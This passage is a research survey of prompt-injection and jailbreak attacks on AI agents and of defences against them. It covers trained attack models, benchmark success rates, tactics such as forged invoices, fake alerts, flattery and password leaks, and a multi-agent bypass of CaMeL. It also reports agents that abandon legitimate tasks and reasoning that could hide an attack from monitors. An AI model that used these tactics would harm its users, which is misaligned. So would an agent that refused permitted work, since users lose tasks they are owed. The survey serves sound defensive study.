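*PISmith* keeps the plain reward of one or zero but changes the training, because the attack model tended to repeat the first few texts that worked and stop trying others. It adds a bonus for variety, which applies when the texts become too similar and grows when successes are rare, and it gives rare successes up to about five times their normal weight. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, on 13 benchmarks of question answering, summarising and similar work, plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of single tries. The variety bonus alone raised the rate to 57%, and both changes together raised it to 87%. The attack model had trained on only 100 examples,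 all from one of the benchmarks.

On AgentDojo, the two methods compare with the best fixed template as follows.

| Target | Best fixed template | AutoInject | PISmith, one try | PISmith, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 48% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | – | 62% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | – | – |

The columns aren't directly comparable. AutoInject optimises separately for each case, within its limit of 260 queries, while PISmith's model trains in advance on AgentDojo's office tasks, which are also part of the test. Training on a wider set of tasks raised PISmith's success rate on GPT-5-nano to 52% with one try and 75% with ten, so the lower figures in the table reflect narrow training at least as much as the strength of the target.

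Training the attacking model helps mainly against harder targets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano, and a version without weight updates or the comparison model succeeded in 91%. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 37% and 17%. Against a weak target, an attacker can do nearly as well by asking an ordinary model for many attack texts and using whichever works.

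The RL-Hammer results here come from researchers who re-ran it to compare it with their own methods. In *PISmith*'s tests against the small MetaSecAlign model, RL-Hammer succeeded on 48% of single tries across the 13 benchmarks, but on InjecAgent it nearly matched PISmith, at 98% against 99%. *Learning to Inject* trained RL-Hammer and AutoInject on GPT-5-nano, then tried the resulting attacks on eight pairs of tasks without further tuning. AutoInject did better on GPT-4o-mini, with 48% against 25%, but RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano, with 25% against 10%. With so few tasks, these results are weak evidence of which method is stronger in general.

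An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the test. AutoInject succeeded in 22% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign on a selection of AgentDojo's hardest tasks, where fixed templates succeeded in at most 3%. Nasr and colleagues reported a 96% success rate against the same model, but with a larger budget, different tasks and an attacker that could read the agent's full output. Developers can retrain a model on the attacks these methods find, although this helps only as far as the model generalises to new attacks.

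### Search and gradients on the same tasks

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) removes some of these differences by running GCG and TAP on the same 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, with four independent runs each. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in about 45% of attempts and GCG in about 24%, although GCG had full access to the model's weights. TAP needed about 0.6 hours per case, compared with 1.5 for GCG. Developing a single text for use across many tasks took 2.4 hours with TAP and almost 22 with GCG.

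GPT-5 was far more resistant. TAP succeeded in under 5% of attempts, whether it wrote a new text for each case or one text for all of them. But with the reusable texts, at least one of the four runs succeeded in 30% of cases, compared with about 14% for texts tailored to a case. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask for is therefore at little disadvantage, at least on familiar kinds of task. On travel bookings, which were absent from the training tasks, the reusable texts never worked on GPT-5.

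The small model, Qwen3-4B, often obeyed a fake system alert ordering it to drop its current task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. It was more likely to follow an instruction that looked like a natural part of the document, such as payment details in a bill it had been asked to read, or a step supposedly required before the user's request could go through. These instructions are harder to filter than fake alerts because a bill with the wrong account number contains little that a filter could detect.

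GCG's texts also transferred poorly to other models. Strings developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded 24% to 36% of the time on two larger models from the same family, but under 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at almost 8% for the reusable strings. The tests used only strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so these rates, if anything, overstate an attacker's chances. An attacker targeting a product built on a leading model can't rely on practising with a free one and usually needs access to the target model, which in most cases means opening an account.

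Success rates on AgentDojo also depend on which kinds of task a study includes, so rates from two studies may not be comparable. A plain instruction with no optimisation succeeded about a quarter of the time in AgentDojo's chat service, and almost never in its office or travel settings. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking tasks, which they found less realistic, while *Learning to Inject* used only the banking tasks for some of its main comparisons.

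### Fifteen rounds against leading models

Most of these experiments targeted small or older models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another. Each model played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing a paper or handling a support ticket that contained a secret. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see every earlier reply. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as it would if the attacker kept opening new sessions.

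In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates rose to 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising when the test ended. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures in the conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Repetition alone could produce a similar rise, even if the attackers learned nothing from their failures. An attack with a 1% chance of success per round would succeed within 15 independent rounds about 14% of the time. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 tries and compared those that could see their earlier attempts with those that could not. The attackers with this feedback succeeded in 13 of 36 contests and the others succeeded in none, so the advantage came from the feedback, at least in those scenarios.

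When the defending model could also see the earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. A developer could similarly let an agent remember suspicious messages from the same sender. But an attacker who writes from a new address each time would evade this defense, and a longer memory gives attackers more places to plant false notes.

The overall rates don't show the large differences between scenarios. Opus gave up a secret password in 30 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 did so in 6 and Gemini in 3. In one contest, Opus refused a direct request for the password but later included it in an explanation of how to encode a connection string. Gemini accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score in 26 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. A company that chose a model by its average rate could miss a serious weakness in the scenario closest to its own product.

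Jain and colleagues also tested a defensive paragraph that told the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. The attackers' success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. Forged authority stopped working in two scenarios, but passwords leaked at the same rate as before. The defence did better than most of the prompts Nasr and colleagues tested, but each contest had only 15 rounds and the attackers hadn't been tuned to the defence.

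The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In an open competition, contestants wrote attacking and defending programs that all had to use the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Success rates differed by more than 26 percentage points between the defending programs and by 23 points between the attacking ones.

No tools ran in the contests between the three leading models. The benchmark checked whether the defender's text contained a secret, a wrong decision or a forbidden action, so it measures something between a jailbreak and a real hijacking. Most pairs of models met only five times per scenario, too few to rank them.

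### Reasoning models as jailbreak attackers

An attacker may need only an off-the-shelf reasoning model and a written instruction. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tested four such models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The researchers instructed each one to jailbreak another model, then let it act on its own. Reasoning models work through a problem in a hidden draft before answering, so they can plan a conversation without revealing the plan. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests on subjects from cybercrime to weapons.

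The preprint's headline success rate of 97.14% means that, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one combination of attacker and target reached a score of 5. Three judge models rated the answers from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, one for each pairing of the four attackers and nine targets, so the figure is closer to a best-of-36 result than to the chance that a given attack on a given model will work.

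The results for each target model are more informative, although they still combine all four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the highest harm rating to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to under 3%. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, without a conversation, no model exceeded about 4%. Persuasion over several turns clearly made a difference, even allowing for the extra attempts. The attackers flattered the target in about 85% of their messages and often claimed an educational purpose. Their instructions already included most of these tactics.

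The judges were also language models and agreed with one another only moderately on some measures. The targets date from 2024 and 2025 and only had to produce text. The study is good evidence that a person without technical skill could have automated a jailbreak of many popular chatbots at that time. It does not estimate how often the same attackers could make an agent send money to a particular account.

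### Attackers weaker than their targets

The experiments only partly support the idea that an attacker must be at least as capable as its target. If that were true, developers could hope to stay safe by keeping their best models ahead of those attackers can get.

The clearest comparison of stronger and weaker attackers comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which ran TAP with GPT-5 and then with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker and kept everything else the same. Against Qwen3-4B, texts tailored to one case succeeded 45% of the time with GPT-5 and 37% with GPT-5-mini. For reusable texts, the rates were 45% and 11%. Against GPT-5 as the target, reusable texts succeeded 4.7% of the time with the stronger attacker and 0.4% with the weaker one. Finding a text that works in many situations seems to require a much more capable attacker than finding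 one that works in a single case.

This also complicates a claim in *Learning to Inject*, which reports 42.5% for AutoInject on Qwen3-4B and 36.6% for TAP with GPT-5-mini as the attacker. With GPT-5, TAP reached 44.6%, so which method scores higher on that target depends on TAP's attacker model.

An attacker model's success depends on more than its capability. Safety training can make it refuse to write the attack. Under the original instructions, GPT-5-mini returned nothing usable in 37% of TAP's failed searches. In some cases it wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the injection. In the jailbreak study, the worst attacker by far was Qwen3 235B, the largest of those whose names give their size. It got a top-rated answer for only 13% of requests, partly because it kept explaining its strategy to the target and sometimes confused its role with the target's. Grok 3 Mini, which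 was sold as a small model, got one for 87%.

Training can also make up for an attack model's small size. AutoInject's attack model has 1.5 billion parameters and PISmith's has 4 billion, and both succeeded against commercial models that are more capable at almost everything else. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes similar results for jailbreaks by trained attack models with a billion parameters. A small model trained over thousands of attempts against one target doesn't need broad capability. Limiting access to powerful models would therefore slow down attackers who rely on prompting more than those who can train their own model.

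An AI system can design the attack method as well as write the attack text. In Claudini, a 2026 project by Panfilov and colleagues, an automated research system searches for new attack algorithms. *Learning to Inject* describes Claudini's algorithms as competitive for prompt injection, but notes that they require the probabilities the target assigns to each token, which many commercial agents don't expose.

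## Experiments in training agents to resist injection

Developers who use adversarial training must choose which attacks to show the model and how to score its answers. Experiments since 2024 suggest that both choices matter more than the number of attacks.

### Marking the untrusted text

StruQ (2024) puts outside content in a separate kind of message in the model's input. In the email assistant, the owner's request would go in one kind of message and the stranger's email in another. The software that assembles the input must ensure that nothing in the email can end that message and begin a new one.

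The model must still learn what the labels mean. The developer takes ordinary tasks, hides an unrelated instruction in the outside content, and trains the model to respond as if it weren't there. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

loss = − Σₜ log P(aₜ | input with the injection),

where aₜ is the action that the original model took at step t when the data was clean. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to take those actions.

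### Preferring the right answer

SecAlign (2025) also shows the model the wrong answer. In one example, the user asks for the recipe for a dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. The loss is

loss = − log σ( β · [ log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)) ] ),

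where P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 59.8% to 6.2%. Much of the drop in completed tasks occurred because SecAlign always placed its training attacks at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the user's request comes after the developer's standing instructions, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty answer.

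Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also has the original model write both answers in each pair, whereas SecAlign took them from an old dataset. With both changes, the agent completed 84.5% of tasks and 1.9% of attacks succeeded. With either change alone, the agent completed only 15.5% of tasks. Answers written by GPT-5, a stronger model, gave worse results than the model's own (57.7% of tasks completed and 7.7% of attacks successful), probably because some of the training went into imitating GPT-5's style.

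The rise above the original 59.8% seems specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call or had repeated the same calls. On three other models, training reduced utility by one or two points. He et al. measured a larger drop on Llama-3.1-8B, from 40% to 30%.

### Ranking instructions by source

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool's output. When instructions conflict, training favours the answer that follows the higher-ranked one. In a later version that uses reinforcement learning, a judge model can score each answer, for instance 1 if it ignored the injection and 0 if it followed it.

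OpenAI trained this ranking into its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, but fixed attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded 47% of the time in tests by He and colleagues. For GPT-5, the success rate on the same benchmark was 0.2% in tests by Chen and colleagues. But GPT-5 followed the injection in 53% of cases on SEP, a benchmark of text tasks in which the injected requests are mostly harmless, possibly because OpenAI concentrated on dangerous actions. GPT-5 also has other, undisclosed defences, so its results don't isolate the effect of the ranking.

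### Scoring each token

A single score for a whole answer can't show which part was wrong. An agent may do what the user asked and then also do what the injection asked. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, score each token separately. The model in training answers a prompt that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same prompt without the injection, and a program calculates how likely that copy would have been to write each token of the answer. The score for token t is

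Aₜ = log P₀(token t | clean input) − log P(token t | input with the injection).

In one of the paper's examples, the user wants an explanation of biodiversity, and the text includes an instruction to add a sentence about winter. The frozen copy was not given that instruction, so it assigns the words about winter a very low probability. Those words therefore score badly, unlike the words about biodiversity.

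SecOPD trains only on simple injections built from templates. To test it, Peng and colleagues trained a new PISmith attacker against each version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and allowed ten tries per case. Every trained version learned from the same 19,000 examples.

| Training | PISmith on SEP, ten tries | Fixed attack on AgentDojo | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
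| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| One score per answer | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD look almost equal against the fixed attack, but PISmith, the trained attacker, defeated Meta-SecAlign nearly every time and SecOPD in about one case in eleven. Peng and colleagues say their result challenges the view that nobody can rely on the model itself for security. But they ran PISmith only on text tasks, where an attack succeeded if it added some words to an answer. They also point out that because SecOPD teaches the model to reason as if there were no injection, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of an attack may find none.

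### Training against a changing attacker

The attacks in these methods stay the same throughout training. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) show in *CODEL* why that may be a problem. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goals but making each attack look like part of a normal workflow and take effect only after several reasonable tool calls. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a separate model that checks the agent's steps.

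CODEL alternates between attack and defence for ten rounds. In each round, a search program looks for attacks that work on the current agent, favouring those that take effect late. A language model, GLM-5.2, writes the attacks. Its weights never change, so the attacker improves through the search alone. The agent then trains on the successful attacks, with a reward for each step of

R = safety + progress − format penalty.

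The safety score is +2 for refusing the injection, −0.5 if the outcome is unclear and −8 for carrying it out. The progress score is +1.2 for advancing the user's task, −0.15 for making no progress and −2.5 for wasting the step. An agent that refuses the injection and advances the task therefore scores 3.2 in total, while one that refuses and wastes the step scores −0.5.

The attacker's success rate fell from 29% in the first round to 3% in the last. When the researchers stopped training the agent and let the search continue, success rose from 27% to 66%, so the attacks were getting better. When they froze the attacks instead, the agent learned to stop almost all of them within three rounds and had little left to learn. On AgentDojo, the agent trained with the full method was hijacked in 4.2% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the agent trained on frozen attacks.

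Yang and colleagues also tested CODEL on two sets of adaptive attacks that were not in its training. The attacks succeeded 8% and 12% of the time against CODEL, compared with 19% and 17% against Meta-SecAlign. Both sets reuse AgentDojo's tasks, which CODEL had trained on, so the results don't show how well it resists attacks during new kinds of tasks.

### A larger collection and a weaker agent

An attack model can supply thousands of training examples. He et al. tested whether the one that finds the most also produces the safest agent. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer for 250 training steps each against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and kept every attack that worked. The attacks targeted 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132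 attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways: by imitation, with a loss like StruQ's, and by reinforcement learning. The reward in reinforcement learning was 1 if the agent completed the user's task and not the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. They tested the trained agents on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not in the training data. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers between messages. TAP and the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used each had about 250 tries per pair.

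The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful of the three attacks worked on. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own method of collecting attacks.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
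| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups. The widest gap was 47.5% against 27.5%, for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The other gaps were only one or two pairs and could easily be due to chance, so the finding rests mostly on a single comparison. This shows that developers can't count on a larger collection to produce a stronger agent, but not that larger collections are usually worse. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and it gave the best results.

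He and colleagues think the main difference is repetition. An attack model that discovers one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn rewards by reusing it on task after task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but their methods for doing so respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that its attack model met the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* therefore advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor's testing covered.

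PIPETTE rewards new techniques directly:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. A program converts the explanations into vectors and finds 32 basic techniques that can be combined to approximate them.
3. For each new attack, a grader model rates how fully the known techniques explain it. The program converts the rating to a score E between 0 and 1.

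The attack model then earns a bonus of

(1 if the attack succeeded, otherwise 0) × (1 − E).

A reworded version of an old trick has an E near 1 and gets almost no bonus. Failed attacks get none, so the attack model can't get the bonus by writing gibberish. The program updates the list of techniques every 25 steps and keeps the earlier material, so the model can't benefit from returning to an old trick.

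To check for repetition, the researchers built lists of techniques from larger and larger parts of each collection and scored how well each list explained the ChatInject attacks. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two lists. A collection can't lose techniques as it grows, so a fall suggests that repeated attacks displaced rarer ones from the list. The score therefore measures repetition as well as coverage.

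The explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody has checked the grader against human ratings, and He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. PIPETTE also drew on 12 pairs at each training step, while PISmith and RL-Hammer drew on four. That difference alone could have made PIPETTE's collection more varied.

### What 250 adaptive tries achieved

The full PIPETTE method also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. Each token earns a score of

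log P(token | told to ignore the injection) − log P(token | told to obey it).

Here, both probabilities come from a model whose input includes the injection, unlike SecOPD's frozen copy. The agent can therefore learn to recognise an injection and still use the data around it.

He and colleagues compared the trained agents with earlier defences on the same 40 pairs. The table gives the share of pairs on which each attack succeeded within about 250 tries.

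| Model | Training against injection | TAP | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

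These are large improvements, but the attackers were weak. The attacks were written by a model with 4 billion parameters that was not told how PIPETTE works. Nasr and colleagues used a far stronger model with 800 queries, and their attacks on MELON worked better when the attacker knew how the defence worked. PIPETTE also collected its attacks only from the original model, so it did not test for weaknesses introduced by its own training.

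The largest model had 27 billion parameters. With only 40 pairs, each successful search changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The researchers chose these pairs because fixed attacks had already worked on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harder than average for that model. On the other hand, AgentDyn shares AgentDojo's tools for email, banking and files, and some of its attackers' goals. PIPETTE was trained on similar tasks, while Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD were trained on ordinary text tasks without tools.

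### Agents that give up

An agent can reach a low attack success rate by abandoning any task that involves suspicious data. Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, but during an injection attack the user's request is still legitimate, so the agent has to finish it.

Training can easily push an agent towards giving up. With a reward of only one or zero, an agent that stops early gets the same score as one that carries out an attacker's theft, so it can't learn from the score which mistake to correct. Imitation did more damage in He and colleagues' experiments, where imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to 15%. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress from CODEL, the share of tasks the agent completed safely during attacks fell from 83% to 49%.

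Detectors that discard suspicious content have a similar problem, and tests on clean data may not reveal it. With PromptGuard screening its inputs, Qwen3-4B completed 64% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without it. Under ChatInject, the attack success rate was only 0.2%, but the agent completed just 16% of users' tasks. The PIPETTE agent completed 58%, with an attack success rate of 1.4%. PromptGuard's setup discards any tool output it flags in full, so an invoice with one hostile sentence never reaches the agent. An owner may accept this for payments, since a late payment costs less than a stolen one. But anyone who can add a sentence to a document can also use this behavior to keep the agent from reading it.

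Utility under attack exposes these failures. In Yang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, TSGuard with Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 3.4% and a utility under attack of zero. They count a task only if the agent completes it without obeying the injection, whereas He and colleagues count a completed task even if the agent also obeyed the injection. Under the search attack, the SecOPD agent completed 37 of the 40 user tasks and was hijacked in 12, so it was hijacked in at least nine of the tasks it completed.

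### Attacks unlike those in training

Resistance to fixed attacks carries over well to new kinds of task. Meta-SecAlign's training included no tool use, yet it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on Qwen3.6-27B from 27% to 2% in Chen and colleagues' tests. This resistance carries over less well to new kinds of attack, as the delayed attacks and PISmith showed. SecOPD and CODEL were more resistant to attacks absent from their training, and PIPETTE did best in its own researchers' tests. No independent group has yet repeated the PIPETTE or CODEL results.

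A method may also work on one model and fail on another. When Yang and colleagues applied SecOPD to Llama-3.1-8B, no attack succeeded on ASB, another agent benchmark, but the agent completed only 14% of ordinary tasks. In tests by He and colleagues on the same benchmark, the original 27-billion-parameter version of SecOPD completed 88% of tasks even under attack.

These methods don't train agents to resist every kind of attack. Chen and colleagues report that injections hidden in images have succeeded against their version of Qwen3.6-27B, and they haven't tested attacks that spread instructions across several messages. Like Peng and colleagues, they assume that the software can identify which parts of the input to trust. That assumption fails when a user tells the agent to carry out the instructions in a document. Learning to ignore instructions also doesn't help when an invoice contains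 a false account number but no instructions.

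## Experiments in limiting what an agent can do

Even the most resistant agents in those training experiments obeyed some injections. A developer can plan for this by using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do once an attacker has fooled the model.

### Fewer permissions

The oldest way to limit an agent is least privilege, which means giving it only the tools and data its job requires. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, compares the effect of the same injection on two agents. The injection does little to an isolated agent with few tools, but it can lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

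Developers can restrict an agent's access at several points. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can open and which outside systems it can contact. Some browsing agents have a "logged out" mode, in which they work without the user's credentials. A company can also give the agent its own account with fewer rights than the user's, so that the bank or mail server rejects any request beyond those rights. An attacker can extract stolen data by getting an agent to open a web address that contains it, so some developers use network rules to block automatic visits to addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

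Some combinations of permissions are much more dangerous than others. Security practitioners call the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", because a stranger can use text the agent reads to make it send private data out. Under Meta's 2025 "rule of two", an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally.

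The email assistant has all three properties. The Frontier Model Forum suggests removing one by letting such an agent read mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each option makes the assistant less useful. The rule of two has no AgentDojo score because it is a design guideline rather than software. An agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. For example, an agent that has no private data but reads web pages and posts on a public forum could publish an attacker's text under its owner's name.

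The software can ask the user for confirmation before taking actions that are hard to undo. If the prompt for a payment shows the payee and the amount, a user who reads it may notice a stranger's account number.

Fixed permissions have to suit every task the agent might receive. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent needs to send email when the user wants to update a colleague, but the same tool can leak data when the user only wants a summary. A fixed permission list that allows email for the first task doesn't protect the second.

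The design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected limit an agent by fixing what it may do for each request before it reads any outside text. In the strictest pattern, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. In another, it lists its tool calls in advance, so hostile text can change the contents of a call but can't add one. A third gives each document to a separate model that may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for the patterns with case studies rather than benchmark scores, but researchers have built and tested the most elaborate one, in which a model writes a program.

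### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, develops an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed splitting an agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describe these steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails or web pages that the tools return.
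2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy, which is itself a small Python function, receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

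Suppose the user tells the email assistant to go through the morning's mail and pay whatever is due. The planning model might write this:

```
for email in get_emails(date="today"):
    bill = ask_quarantined_model("Is this a bill? Amount and account?", email)
    if bill.is_bill:
        pay(amount=bill.amount, account=bill.account)
```

The company that runs the assistant has added a policy on payments. If the user typed the account number, the payment goes through. If the number came from an email, it must match an account on the contact list.

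On the first morning, the inbox contains the stranger's message, which causes the quarantined model to report a bill with the attacker's account number. The policy denies the payment because the number isn't on the contact list and the interpreter has tagged it as coming from an outside email. If the message had asked for a copy of the inbox instead, the attack would have failed earlier, because the program has no step that sends mail and the quarantined model can't add one.

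The next day, the inbox contains an honest invoice from a plumber the user hired last week. The program is the same, and the quarantined model reads the invoice correctly. But the plumber's account number also comes from an outside email and isn't on the contact list, so the policy denies this payment too. The tags record where a number came from, not whether the sender is honest. To pay the plumber, the user has to type the number in or add the plumber to the list.

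### What the separation guarantees

Since the planning model never reads untrusted text, that text can't add a step to the program. It can only influence which existing branches run, for example by making an email look like a bill. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, and it holds however the attacker words the injection.

Limiting an agent to permitted steps doesn't protect the data inside those steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which states several defences in a form that a computer can check, describes a program that reads private notes and answers an email. An injection makes the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply, and the program sends it. CaMeL's reader tags stop this because the reply inherits the notes' restriction on who can read them.

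Tags that follow only the data still miss some leaks. A program might send one fixed message when a private note contains "yes" and another when it contains "no". Neither message contains private data, but the recipient learns which word was in the note.

The guarantee can also fail when CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three, in which a coordinating agent used one agent to search a database and another to send messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their programs, but the coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model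 treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the details to the outside address.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers had already built an attack that defeats CaMeL in each agent, but the benchmark contains few attacks of that kind, so protecting each agent separately looks almost sufficient in these results. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed, though less so with stronger models.

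### FIDES and labels for secrecy and trust

CaMeL fixes its whole program at the start. FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both as versions of Willison's two-model idea.

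Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read it. When the agent combines x and y,

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns data with more restrictive labels than the planning model's current input, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model summarise it. If the planning model opens the variable, its input becomes untrusted from then on.

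Two kinds of policy then apply to tool calls. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the choice to take it was based on trusted data. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient is on that information's list of readers. A developer can apply the first policy to parts of a call, for instance by requiring that a message's recipient be trusted while allowing its text to come from a web page.

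The guarantee covers data that passes directly into a call, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost any outgoing call once the agent had read something secret.

In a test of FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and a fixed attack, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

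| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Policies on an ordinary agent | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

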